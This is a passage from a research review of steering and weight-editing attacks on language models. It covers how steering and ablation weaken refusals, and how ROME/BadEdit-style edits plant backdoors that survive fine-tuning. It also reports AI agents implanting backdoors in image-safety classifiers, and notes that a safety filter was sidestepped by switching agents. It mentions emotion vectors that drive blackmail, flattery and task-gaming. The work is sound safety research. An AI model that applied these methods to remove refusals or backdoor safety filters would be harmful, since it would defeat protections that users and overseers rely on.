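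The second level concerns how the model represents the request. Suppose it refuses when a harmfulness score w·h exceeds some threshold, where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If w·v is negative and α is large enough, a harmful request's score drops below the threshold. In a late layer, compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. These percentages are only rough because they come from a two-dimensional map that distorts distances. Like any probe result, they also don't show that the model's behaviour depends on such a score. The evidence for the first level is more direct.

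### Random vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) also steered models with random vectors that, unlike those described so far, did not represent anything. Without steering, the models, which had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, complied with none of 100 harmful requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

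In one test, researchers applied 1,000 random vectors to each of three models. Average compliance with harmful requests was 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5 7B. The vectors were large, at 50% to 75% of the length of a typical activation. Still, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 1%, and the judge model counted incoherent replies as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the result.

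Sparse autoencoder features did about as much damage. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 of them also produced average compliance of 4.6%, and 817 led the model to answer at least one harmful request. In a matched comparison on a single request, they did 1 to 4 points worse than random vectors. The most damaging features had innocent labels, such as "brand identity", and none worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests. A feature's success on one kind of request did little to predict its success on others, so listing dangerous features in advance is impractical.

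Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the harmful features and the refusal direction. Random vectors also overlap very little with it. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, along any given direction. These small overlaps seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that overlap predicts the damage.

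The two results may be compatible. Trait vectors can overlap noticeably with the refusal direction, and the overlap indicates whether steering with them will strengthen or weaken refusal. But removing the overlap left most of the effect in place, so trait vectors must also disturb refusal in other ways, and random vectors may disturb it only in those ways. The random-vector experiment also started from zero compliance, so it could not have detected any vector that strengthened refusal.

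If random vectors weaken refusal, someone who doesn't know what a model's directions mean can still do some damage, provided they can add numbers to the activations. But most random vectors fail on most requests, whereas ablating the refusal direction made the largest Qwen models comply with roughly four in five requests on a different test. Trial and error can close part of this gap. Korznikov and colleagues turned random steering into a deliberate attack that needed no weights or harmful training data. It raised compliance in Falcon3 7B from 5.7% to 63.4%, but did worse than plain random steering on Qwen2.5 32B. Steering requires access to the internals, and knowledge of them seems to make the result more dependable.

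### Steering toward bad behaviour on purpose

A model that no longer refuses produces dangerous content only when someone asks for it, whereas a model with bad aims might do so unprompted. Researchers study this second problem through *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines what such training changes inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed these features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They call the most effective one a "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced malicious or unethical answers to prompts such as one asking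 what the model would do as ruler of the world, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. In both cases the researchers kept incoherent replies to 10% or less.

The original GPT-4o had not been through the bad fine-tuning, so the feature seems to be part of what the model had already learned. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a similar result with a different tool. It also found that steering induced misalignment in an ordinary model more strongly than it suppressed misalignment in a fine-tuned one.

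Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared steering directly with the fine-tuning that causes the problem. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same prompts, and averaged the difference in activations:

v = mean of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original)

They then steered the original model with this vector. The table gives the percentage of replies that were both harmful and coherent on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

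| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering made all six models more harmful than fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned models also tended to include stray code in their answers. The steered models did this less, which would make their harmful replies easier to use.

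The comparison favours steering, however, because the researchers set α to 3, which added three times the average change that fine-tuning had made. In separate trials on Qwen3.5-27B with different harmful requests, steering at α = 1 produced harmful replies 0.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The rate under steering reached 37.4% at α = 2.5 and fell to zero at α = 5, the highest setting, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count. An auditor who tested only that setting and looked only at the harm score would have judged the model safe.

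To obtain their vector, Cao and colleagues also needed a model that someone had already fine-tuned on bad data. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. Their experiment therefore shows that steering can transfer and amplify misalignment, but gives no evidence that it can replace the fine-tuning. It is also unclear how much of the harm is emergent misalignment in the usual sense, because both test sets consist of direct harmful requests and a model could score badly just by losing its refusals. The OpenAI experiment used open-ended questions, so it is better evidence that steering can change whether a model gives harmful answers when it isn't asked for them.

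Anthropic's work on *persona vectors* (2025) treats character traits in the same way. A persona vector is a direction for a trait, and researchers can add it to induce the trait or subtract it to suppress it. The traits include a tendency to make things up, sycophancy, and "evil", which *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines as actively seeking to harm and manipulate people out of malice. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) credits the Anthropic work with establishing that such steering can control sycophancy. It found that vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, also reduced the tendency to favour sycophantic answers, 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model.

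A tool for suppressing a bad trait can therefore also induce it, since only the sign of α differs. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) acknowledges this about its own method for making models safer. The asymmetry in *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that one use may be easier than the other, but finding the direction is most of the work for both.

Steering can also change how a model behaves in situations more complex than answering questions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for emotions such as calm and desperation from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations over stories about characters who feel them. They found that these representations influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters the user, or games a task instead of doing it properly.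 A list of obviously dangerous directions would probably omit calm, because nothing about the word suggests that it affects blackmail.

### Who is in a position to steer

OpenAI and Anthropic ran the GPT-4o and Claude experiments on their own models. Customers without white-box access could not repeat them, so for closed models, these results are mainly relevant to people and AI agents working inside the developer.

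Some services do let customers steer models. Korznikov and colleagues used a public service run by the interpretability company Goodfire to strengthen the "brand identity" feature in Llama 3.1 8B at the default settings. Asked for a scam email, the model said it would not write one, then wrote it. But Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so steering adds little to what a determined attacker could already do with it. People who download ready-made steering vectors face a different risk, because someone may have tampered with them. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight open-source steering libraries and distribution platforms lacked adequate integrity checks.

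Accidental damage could also reach users of closed models. If a developer steers a model to improve its formatting, every customer gets the steered version, and the automated attacks in the JSON experiment needed only text prompts. However, the evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly small ones, and a commercial service might catch the harmful replies with a separate filter. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model for safety before release and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. The same precaution applies to an interpretability agent, which could weaken a model's refusals while studying something as harmless as punctuation.

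## Experiments that implant behaviour by editing weights

Unlike steering, weight editing changes a model permanently. Researchers developed a precise way to do it while studying where a language model stores facts. Others soon noticed that the same method could plant a backdoor.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a test called causal tracing to locate facts inside GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They gave the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the name "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated the noisy run but restored the original activation at a single place. If the right answer became more likely again, that place carried information about the fact.

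Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLP modules, and little came from attention modules.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs work like a lookup table. An MLP has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the activation at the end of "Space Needle" into a list of numbers k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk. The MLP adds this value to the residual stream, and later layers use it to produce "Seattle". To change the fact, an editor alters W so that the same key yields a different value.

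A two-dimensional example shows how. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let the key be k = (1, 0). The current value is then (1, 0), and suppose the editor wants v* = (0, 1). The difference is v* − Wk = (−1, 1). Treating the vectors as columns, the editor adds the product of this difference and the key:

W' = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ

In numbers, the rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rows of the added matrix are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the rows of W' are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), because that key is at right angles to the edited one. But the output changes for a key that overlaps with the edited one. For example, (0.6, 0.8) used to map to itself and now maps to (0, 1.4).

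Keys in a real model overlap, so the method of Meng and colleagues, called ROME (rank-one model editing), includes a correction:

W' = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys the model produces on ordinary text. With this correction, the edit gives k exactly the new value while changing the values of other keys as little as possible overall. If C is the identity and k has length 1, the formula reduces to the toy case.

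The editor still needs a value v*, and nobody knows how to write "in Paris" directly as a list of numbers. ROME finds v* by gradient descent, the automatic method also used to train models. It adjusts a vector step by step until the model answers "Paris" when that vector replaces the MLP's output.

In one demonstration, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then described him as a physician in differently worded passages, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Across 7,500 such false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on practically every original prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The researchers warned that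 people could abuse direct editing to add misinformation or bias.

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), by much the same group, introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands together. MEMIT calculates the best compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones, and spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, up from 26.4%. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%.

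### A backdoor as an entry in the table

A backdoor is the same kind of change, made to a key that only its author would supply. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat backdoors as a knowledge-editing problem. The researchers used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four tasks: judging whether a review is positive, sorting news by topic, completing facts, and giving an opinion on a topic. In the review task, the edited model was supposed to call a review negative whenever it contained a chosen marker, and to judge other reviews normally. A marker's activations vary with the sentence around it, so the researchers wrote several entries for each backdoor.

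Each backdoor needed 15 examples. For the review and news tasks, the edit took about two minutes of computing for GPT-2 XL and about six for GPT-J. The researchers then trained the edited models further on clean data, either for the same task or for general instruction-following. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent before and after this training.

| Task | Later training | GPT-2 XL, before → after | GPT-J, before → after |
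|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Same task | 100 → 100 | 100 → 89.3 |
| News topics | Same task | 99.95 → 99.9 | 100 → 85.1 |
| Facts | Instructions | 99.8 → 99.9 | 99.97 → 99.9 |
| Opinions | Instructions | 96.4 → 82.5 | 96.9 → 84.4 |

A company that downloads such a model and adapts it for its own use could therefore leave the backdoor largely intact. The edits also had little effect on ordinary use. On an unrelated test of conversational question answering, GPT-J's score fell from 55.6% to 55.5%.

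However, these backdoors made the models give wrong labels, false facts and negative opinions, not help with crimes. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also had no refusal training for the edit to overcome. More recently, in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) turned steering vectors into lasting weight changes in chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The edited models answered many more harmful requests when a marker was present.

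### Taking a backdoor apart and rebuilding it

In BadEdit, the researchers chose a behaviour and searched for weights that would produce it. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, tried to work out how an existing backdoor operates, and tested their explanation by building a replacement. If a simple component built from the explanation does the same job as the original, the explanation is probably at least partly right. Because the explanation also describes how to make a backdoor, the same experiment served both to understand backdoors and to implant one.

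Lamparth and Reuel first created backdoors by poisoning training data. Their smallest models had 338,000 parameters and learned from lists of positive, negative and sometimes neutral words instead of real sentences. A trigger word made these models switch from positive words to negative ones. The researchers replaced the output of one module at a time with its average, and found that doing this to any MLP stopped the models from switching.

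Next, the researchers replaced an MLP with a much simpler component that kept only one or two directions from the MLP's activations, each with an adjustable strength. In one toy model, negative words made up 35% of the ten most likely next words after the trigger, both before and after the replacement. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the strengths to achieve it. Better evidence is that changing the strength afterwards moved the figure between 0% and 42%. Similar adjustments to a replaced attention module had little effect.

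The explanation held up less well in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and writes real sentences. Here the backdoor produced toxic text, and Lamparth and Reuel measured its success by the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned. The original backdoor scored 0.29. Averaging out two early MLPs reduced this to 0.12, and the simple replacements raised it only to 0.19. When they used the same approach to insert a backdoor into a clean copy of the model, the score reached 0.06 at best, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. They concluded that their method was unlikely to interest real attackers.

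BadEdit used optimisation to find the values and had a less detailed account of the mechanism than the other study, yet it produced a much stronger backdoor, and in larger models. The two studies implanted different behaviours, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

### How much an editor has to understand

ROME seems to depend on knowing where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried to overwrite each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best where the trace is strongest.

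The tracing results did not predict where edits would succeed. At the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, though only some do. Every module adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer may override what the others contribute.

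Tracing is still useful despite this result. Averaged over many facts, its results pointed Meng and colleagues to the MLPs and to the last token of the subject's name, and edits do work best at that token. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in blanks throughout a passage instead of writing from left to right. Edits to these models also worked well at the subject's name and much worse after it. The best layers overlapped with the ones tracing identified but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

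Park and Jo's study also includes a case where understanding helped. Edits in these models often failed when the new answer was several tokens long. They traced the failures to the partly filled answers that the model produces while writing, which the editing method did not account for. Including these states in the optimisation restored most of the lost performance.

Optimising an edit can make up for not knowing where to make it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the small units that make up attention modules. Heads selected by a probe worked much better than random ones when the change was a vector computed from average activations. When the change was optimised instead, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and about as well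 as fine-tuning heads throughout the model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor has found where a behaviour is located.

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the same flexibility. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one part of a model at a time on 1,000 facts, trying 160 parts in Llama 3 8B alone. Training nearly any part was enough to teach the model the new facts. The choice of part had more effect on whether the model recognised paraphrases and kept its other abilities.

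The same seems to be true of backdoors. BadEdit used tracing to choose which layers to edit, then found that edits succeeded across a wide range of middle layers. Lamparth and Reuel found that replacing the outputs of layers beyond the eighth with their averages did little to the backdoor in GPT-2 Medium. Yet freezing the MLP in layer 16 or 22 during training on poisoned data weakened the resulting backdoor at least as much as freezing the MLP in layer 2.

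Using these methods takes less understanding than inventing them. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer, without tracing. The key-value account was necessary to design the method, but a user can run it without being able to explain how it works.

The objection from localisation is therefore a weak argument against the danger of weight editing. It mainly weakens the claim that the danger comes from detailed knowledge of a particular model. It also means that auditors can't assume an attacker edited the place where tracing finds a fact. However, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple form of a ROME edit can help reveal which layer changed.

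### Damage to other abilities

The toy matrix showed how an edit can affect overlapping keys as well as its target. One edit may do little harm, but the damage from many can build up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring facts steadily deteriorated as researchers applied up to 2,000 MEMIT edits one after another.

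Making many edits one after another can damage a model far more than making them in one batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, successive edits with MEMIT ruined both the edits and the model's general language ability by the 2,000th edit. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, did better but also failed by then. Making 10,000 edits in one batch still worked. The paper attributes the difference to how large the weights can become. In the worst case, their size grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if it takes them into account. A sequential method that reproduces the batch solution at every step avoids this growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang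 and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to disruption of the most important directions in the weight matrices, and reports that protecting these directions helps in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

These failures offer little protection against someone implanting a single backdoor, because that does not take thousands of edits. They are a bigger obstacle to rewriting much of what a model knows.

The usual tests can also miss damage caused by editing. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method, some of which used fine-tuning. Three combinations ended up scoring no better than guessing on a broad multiple-choice test, even though every edit still appeared successful. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5 7B, the score fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. But when Anand gave that model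 retrieved documents that contradicted one another, its accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 45.4%. BadEdit showed small side effects on a handful of tests, but none of those tests would have detected this kind of harm, though BadEdit also made far fewer edits.

### Small models and shallow changes

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. BadEdit's larger model had 6 billion parameters, and *CounterMoral*, two years later, relied mainly on GPT-2 XL. Lamparth and Reuel caution that backdoor mechanisms may be harder to locate in larger models. Hase and colleagues also tested no model above 6 billion parameters, so their objection might not hold for larger ones.

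One test on a larger model gives some reason to doubt how broadly such edits change behaviour. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used AlphaEdit to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model relied on the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it defended the claim when challenged. The edits often implanted one aspect of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief. Fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents often succeeded, except with claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

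The test was hard for AlphaEdit because it works on single statements, so Slocum and colleagues had to break a story of several paragraphs into many separate edits. A backdoor that only changes the reply to one marker may not need a coherent belief, though making a model pursue a hidden aim in many unfamiliar situations probably would. None of these experiments implanted such an aim by editing weights.

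## Tests of AI agents that locate and edit internal mechanisms

In nearly all the experiments so far, human researchers decided where to look inside a model and what to change. AI agents can now do part of this work.

### Agents built to investigate

An early example is MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues presented in 2024. It is a general model that handles both images and text, equipped with tools for experimenting on image-recognition networks. The agent could find the pictures that most strongly activated a neuron, generate pictures, and edit them to see whether the activation changed. When the researchers asked what a neuron responded to, MAIA proposed an explanation, tested it and revised it. Its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

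Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to safety in 2025. Their investigator agent had to find a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. It could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its sparse autoencoder features. The agent found the underlying cause in 13% of single investigations, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

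AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, extends this kind of test to 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and does not disclose it when asked. The researchers gave an agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour. White-box tools, which use access to the model's internals, gave it no clear gain. It did best with tools that work without that access, by generating varied prompts and analysing the replies.

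That result suggests that an agent with white-box access may still make little use of it. But these agents had to discover an unknown behaviour. Someone who wants to remove refusals or implant a backdoor has an easier task, because they already know which behaviour to change.

### Choosing one feature out of 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill, finding the feature inside a model that best represents a given concept. Each of the 20 tasks names a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filings or drug doses, and one of two layers in Gemma 2 9B. A ready-made sparse autoencoder splits the layer's activations into 131,072 features, and the agent must submit one of them. The agent writes test texts, sees which features respond and compares the candidates. Ten agents, all built on general-purpose models, attempted every task three times without internet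 access.

Each submission received three scores. The *Rank* score measures how prominently the feature responds to texts that express the concept. The evaluators ranked all the features by their activation on each text and averaged the submitted feature's position. They compared this average, r, with that of a reference feature selected by human experts:

Rank = 100 × 2r_expert / (r + r_expert)

An agent scores 100 if its feature matches the expert's. If the expert's feature has an average position of 10 and the agent's has 30, the agent scores 50.

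The *Activation* score measures how selective the feature is. It depends on the probability p that the feature is more active on a random text expressing the concept than on a random control text, with ties counting half. Some controls are easy to confuse with the concept, such as an English text about the Portuguese language.

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2p − 1)

Guessing gives p = 0.5 and a score of 0, while p = 0.95 gives 90.

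For the *Steering* score, the evaluators steered Gemma with the feature while it answered a set of prompts. A judge model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the replies expressed the concept. The evaluators compared this rating, T, with the ratings for the unsteered model and for a random direction of the same length:

Steering = 100 × max(0, T − the higher of the two comparison ratings) / 4

If the rating rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the score is 50. The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows the expert baseline and five of the ten agents.

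| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agent nearly matched the experts at selecting features that respond to the right texts (92.91 against 98.92). At steering, the best agent scored well below the experts (31.47 against 57.75).

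The agents could only measure activations during the search, and the evaluators did the steering after the agents had submitted their choices, so the results don't show that the agents are bad at steering. Some of the expert features, by contrast, came from a public collection of steering presets. The evaluators also limited the strength of the agents' features to keep the replies readable, but left the expert features at their existing strengths. The gap therefore mostly shows that a feature's response to text is a poor guide to its effect on the model. An agent that could steer, look at the result and choose again might do considerably better.

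The agents also made mistakes that more access would not fix. In one Portuguese task, Opus 5 wrote sensible test texts and then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). When GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, its candidate responded strongly to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this response as negligible. Opus 5 did much better on the concept "cat". It suspected that a promising feature was only detecting the letters "cat", confirmed this with phrases such as "copycat killer", and chose the expert's feature instead.

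Agents that wrote more texts did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 115 different texts per task and came seventh overall, while the winner, Kimi K3, averaged 39.

Tan and colleagues also compared the agents' overall scores with an index of general AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found a rank correlation of 0.8. A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the lists are unrelated. Models with more general ability thus tended to do better at this task too, although ten models at most is a small sample. The correlation can't show whether training could improve one skill without the other, because all the agents compared were general-purpose.

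### Weight-space programming

Unlike the agents in that test, agents doing weight-space programming change the model they are studying. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). In their best-known example, which had a harmless aim, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without running a training loop. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

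The edit raised the mathematics score by making the model less repetitive, not by teaching it mathematics. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and Barry (2026) notes in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that 93% of its answers on this test reached the length limit. After the edit, 33.1% did. The score on a test of instruction-following also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, because the model had been getting stuck there too. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in this way. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could remove an obstacle that hid an ability but could not add a missing ability. This limit offers little reassurance about misuse, because refusal is also an obstacle to using abilities the model already has.

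Researchers at UC San Diego worked out what the edit does. According to Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Astra first read some of Qwen's answers and confirmed that looping was the problem. It then generated short texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction that isolates looping. Finally, it changed the output weights of MLP modules at selected places so that they pushed the activations along a fixed direction. An edit of this type can be written as

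W' = W + vuᵀ

where v is the direction of the push and u determines its strength. For an input k, the module's output becomes

W'k = Wk + (u·k)v

The second term is steering with a strength, u·k, that depends on what the model is processing, so the output stays the same where u·k is zero. The change has the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. Zhi Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra behaved like a clever researcher applying known techniques.

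Other critics also objected to the claim that Astra edits weights "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that the original post combines different kinds of experiment. Astra saw only the raw weights when it identified which game a small network had learned to play, but it wrote and ran Python programs to repair Qwen. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the eight experiments involved thousands of trials, while others depend on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did.

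An agent that only matches a competent researcher could still be dangerous, because people without that training can ask it to do the work. A stronger reason to think agents matter less is that simpler software might do the same job. Astra spent about eight hours choosing which of Qwen's weights to change and by how much. Barry got the same result by solving two standard optimisation problems, which took about a minute each, and changed an eighth as many weights. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the agent with a fixed procedure and applies it to language models with 27 billion or more parameters. If such procedures work as well for harmful edits, people could use them even if access to agents were restricted. But somebody still has to recognise which procedure suits the problem, and Astra did that itself in the Qwen experiment.

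### Replications and limits

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated several of the original experiments over three days. They asked Astra to write the weights of small networks that play video games, in a single reply and without tools. Its networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. New networks for two altered versions of the game that exist nowhere else averaged 515, so Astra was not recalling a network from its training data.

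The researchers suspected that Astra was devising a simple program and translating it into weights. To check, they asked two agents to turn one of the Breakout networks back into code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. Astra did much worse on handwritten digits, which are hard to recognise by explicit rules. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for ordinary training.

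Astra's ability to read weights was also limited. In the original game networks, each first-layer weight corresponds to a known square of the board and a labelled kind of object, so the weights form a rough map of the board. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could learn more than this layout from the weights. It reliably worked out where things were but mostly missed the rules. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. Someone checking a network for hidden behaviour would need to know what the network does, which a map of its inputs doesn't show.

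*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests agents on 42 tasks involving networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could read small networks and write working ones, but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 across all the tasks.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In models with 7 billion parameters, six completed edits averaged 89.7% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. However, this average excludes runs that the agents failed to finish. The agents also used knowledge about the task beyond the training examples, and their edits worked only for the wordings on which the agents expected to be scored. The paper concludes that the method adds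 "legibility, not accuracy", meaning that people can see in the weights what the edit does.

### Backdoors on request

Within weeks of the original post, researchers were testing whether agents would use the same skill to implant backdoors. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose models the weights of three small classifiers, one for handwritten digits, one for photographs, and a half-billion-parameter language model for news articles. The five models had to edit each classifier so that it gave a particular wrong answer whenever a chosen marker was present. They received no examples from the task and could not run or train the classifiers.

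The table shows how many of the five succeeded completely and how Astra's edits affected each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, when the marker was absent.

| Classifier | Editors with 100% attack success | Accuracy before → after Astra's edit | Weights Astra changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 of 5 | 94.99 → 94.99 | 6 |
| Photographs | 4 of 5 | 91.96 → 90.53 | 83,407 |
| News articles | 1 of 5 | 94.79 → 94.50 | 119,300 |

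Astra was the only editor to succeed on all three. On the news classifier, the other four editors achieved attack success rates between 0.88% and 3.45%, close to the unedited model's 0.94%. Some of them also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Kimi's edit lowered it to 80.73% and DeepSeek's to 75.52%. The number of changed weights did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy. On the photograph classifier, DeepSeek changed the fewest weights of the four successful editors but reduced accuracy the most, to 69.47%.

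A success rate of 100% here means that the edited classifier obeyed the marker every time. An agent asked to implant a backdoor may still fail. Wang, Lu and Li cannot say how often an editor failed or refused before it returned a working model, because they lack complete records of the attempts. Their results show that such edits are possible, at least in small classifiers.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to implant backdoors in open-weight image-screening models, which people might rely on to catch harmful content. The backdoors were meant to make the edited models rate an unsafe image as safe when a marker was present. The attack succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the test set. Performance on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

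Opus 5.5 also implanted backdoors in two models that answer questions about text in images, with success rates from 78% to 100%. Each completed attack cost less than $30, and those on the image-screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours each.

Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the eight combinations of agent and target, in which Mythos 5.2 was editing an image-screening model called LlavaGuard. Opus 5.5 completed the same task on LlavaGuard, so the filter blocked one attempt but did not protect the target. Judging by the cost figures, trying another agent would probably not have cost much.

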